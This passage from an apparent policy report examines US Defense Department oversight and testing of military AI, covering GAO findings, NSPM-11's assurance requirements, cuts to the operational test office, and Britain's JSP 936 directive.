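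The Responsible AI Working Council is where US Defense Department components are meant to share their practices. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, other work took priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the council could have helped with problems they had during that gap. For example, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to get other components' practices while it built its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they meet, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

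A council does no testing, and a good engineering team can work without one, but it becomes more important when military components have to rely on one another's test results. ExecutiveGov lists inconsistent interpretations of the Responsible AI guidance among the problems the council is supposed to resolve. For example, the Army might accept a recogniser as reliable if it makes one error in 100, while the Navy insists on one in 1,000. Hegseth's counter-drone memo tells commands to accept one another's test results, which is sensible only if they all use roughly the same standard for passing.

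In August 2025 the Department also moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary to Emil Michael, whose office runs the Barrier Removal Board. The staff who promote rigorous testing now work for an official whose office can waive many of the testing rules. This could help them if Michael wants strong tests, since he can settle disputes quickly. If he doesn't, they can no longer go directly to the deputy secretary, who outranks him.

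### The Department's response

The Department agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, to write the council's charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short to judge, so the Department's response to earlier advice is a better guide. GAO had already asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the Department's AI workforce. The Department partly agreed, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money to finish. That recommendation was still open in May 2026, and GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Department to act on it.

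The official meaning of "Responsible AI" has widened. Under Hicks's memo it meant oversight, testing, monitoring and training. GAO notes that under Hegseth's January strategy it also means using models without vendors' limits on lawful military uses. The two meanings are compatible, because a model without those limits can still pass demanding tests. But the strategy requires the CDAO to align existing AI guidance with it, and it sets deployment deadlines but no reliability thresholds.

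The Department can fairly point out that Responsible AI was always meant to speed adoption, because troops will use software they trust. Hegseth has complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", and a plan with 64 lines of effort and a council that stopped meeting fairly illustrate his complaint. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also treats responsibility and effectiveness as the same thing, but he concludes that the military needs rigorous testing and training so that operators know a system's limits. Hegseth's complaint is a reason to replace slow committees with a short list of mandatory tests, but a poor reason to leave the tests to each project.

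### An assurance pillar without a named office

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI across the defence and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and moved the priority from cautious governance to fast adoption, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). NSPM-11's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

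Assurance has two parts, which Carahsoft, a company that sells software to the government, summarises in a guide to the memorandum. First, agencies must make sure that neither a supplier nor an enemy can switch off, weaken or change a system in use unless the government knows and agrees. Second, the AI itself must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with rigorous testing throughout.

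The part about interference is close to an engineering requirement. A tester could ask a vendor's engineers to try to alter a copy of the deployed system without permission, and count how often they succeed. Testing the other part would first require deciding what error rate counts as reliable and what an operator must be able to make the system do. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* reports that the memorandum also tells agencies to update their rules on testing and risk management, so those decisions may come later.

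Kane and Chaudhry doubt that tested requirements will come soon enough. They object that NSPM-11 requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but does not specify which office is responsible for assurance and directs no funding for it. In their view, the White House is telling agencies to adopt the models now and build the necessary systems later.

The objection about money is the weaker of the two because only Congress can appropriate funds, though the president could have told agencies to reserve part of their AI budgets for testing or to ask Congress for more. The objection about responsibility is harder to answer, because NSPM-11 gives timed tasks to named officials, including the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, and the White House could easily have named someone for this task. An official who misses the 30-day deadline will have to explain why,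 but it is not clear who will have to answer for a model that goes out on time after a weak test.

Within the Department of Defense, the CDAO looks like the natural owner because the Pathway already puts it in charge of Responsible AI. But its Responsible AI division had three people. Kane and Chaudhry's two complaints are therefore connected, because naming the CDAO would achieve little without funding for staff.

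### Cuts at the test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, which gives the office some independence from the people who run weapons programmes.

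On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The size of the cut depends on whether one counts people in post or authorised posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the number of people in post fell from 94 to 46. GAO found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter to Hegseth of 12 August 2026 from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) and other members of the armed services committees. The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, but they take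 most of their figures from a GAO audit.

The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 to 173, though GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) attributes this to several factors. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about two before the cuts to nearly six afterwards. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months, because the reorganisation ended the support contract with the institute that managed it. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

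None of these figures is specific to AI, and the law still requires operational tests of major weapons. But two of the problems GAO found are especially likely to affect military AI. The reorganisation restricted the staff's access to secure rooms, which makes it harder to oversee classified programmes. In February 2026, the office's list also included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. GAO raised the concern that the services might be using that route, and other rapid prototyping, to avoid operational testing. A drone whose software changes every few weeks is the kind of project a service would want to put on a fast route.

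The Department does have written methods for testing AI weapons. In December 2024, five months before the cuts, it issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the office has done with these methods since then. Its annual reports, the first place to look for an assessment of an AI system, had all disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

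### What Congress has added

Congress responded to the cuts through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Section 904 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the test office to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for outside research support. The signatories of the August letter say that GAO's audit shows the Department is not complying.

The same act requires a team from across the Department to write a common framework for assessing AI models by 2027. This is the closest Congress has come to a general test requirement for the frontier models on military networks, but the Department will choose the tests and the pass marks. It could follow its system safety standard and demand more evidence for a model that ranks targets than for one that summarises travel rules. A framework that only listed topics to consider would have the same weakness as the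 tenets.

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence has gone further in its written policy. It published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The first part is a directive that people in British defence must follow, whereas Hicks's memo set out what the Pentagon hoped its components would do.

JSP 936 covers the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, at every stage from design to retirement. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their system, seek approval from someone more senior as the risk rises, and verify and validate the system throughout its life. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who answers for compliance. British ministers have therefore put named people in charge, which Kane and Chaudhry say the White House did not do. But the directive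 does not set a universal error rate, so a project's safety still depends on the threshold its team chooses and on whether an approving officer is willing to reject it.

There is little public evidence that people follow JSP 936. The senior officers describe their progress in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which also reports on the meetings of an advisory panel with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. A ministry's account of its own progress can show that it has appointed people and held meetings, but it is weak evidence that a given recogniser passed a realistic test.

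No British auditor appears to have published a project-by-project survey like GAO's, so the United States has better public evidence of whether officials follow its rule, even though that rule is weaker than Britain's. It is unclear whether British projects have fewer gaps, because nobody outside the ministry seems to have looked for them in the same way.

### What secrecy can explain

The Department's defenders can reply that armed forces classify much of their testing to hide weaknesses from the enemy. Outsiders would therefore probably see few results even if the Department tested everything thoroughly.

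The lack of a published error rate for Maven is almost no evidence that nobody has measured one. As a rough calculation, suppose the Department is equally likely to have tested a system properly or not, and that it would publish the results of one proper test in ten. If no results appear, the chance that it tested the system properly falls only from 50% to about 47%.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for GAO's findings, which are not about missing publications. Officials working on the projects said they did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects, and they would not normally need a public report to find out. Secrecy also does not explain seven empty posts or a council that stopped meeting. It can even make testing worse, as it did for the Marines who could not use the Department's tools on classified systems and for the test staff who lost access to secure rooms.

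The Department can also protect secrets without withholding everything about its tests. When the test office's annual report is classified, the law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version too, and the reports that vanished from the website were all unclassified. The Department could publish three numbers that would not help an enemy fool any of its AI systems: how many systems an independent team had tested in the past year, how many had failed at the first attempt, and how many the Department had fielded under a waiver.

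An officer with the right clearance can ask to see a system's test results before she relies on it. If nobody can produce them, she can rule out classification as the reason, which the public cannot do.
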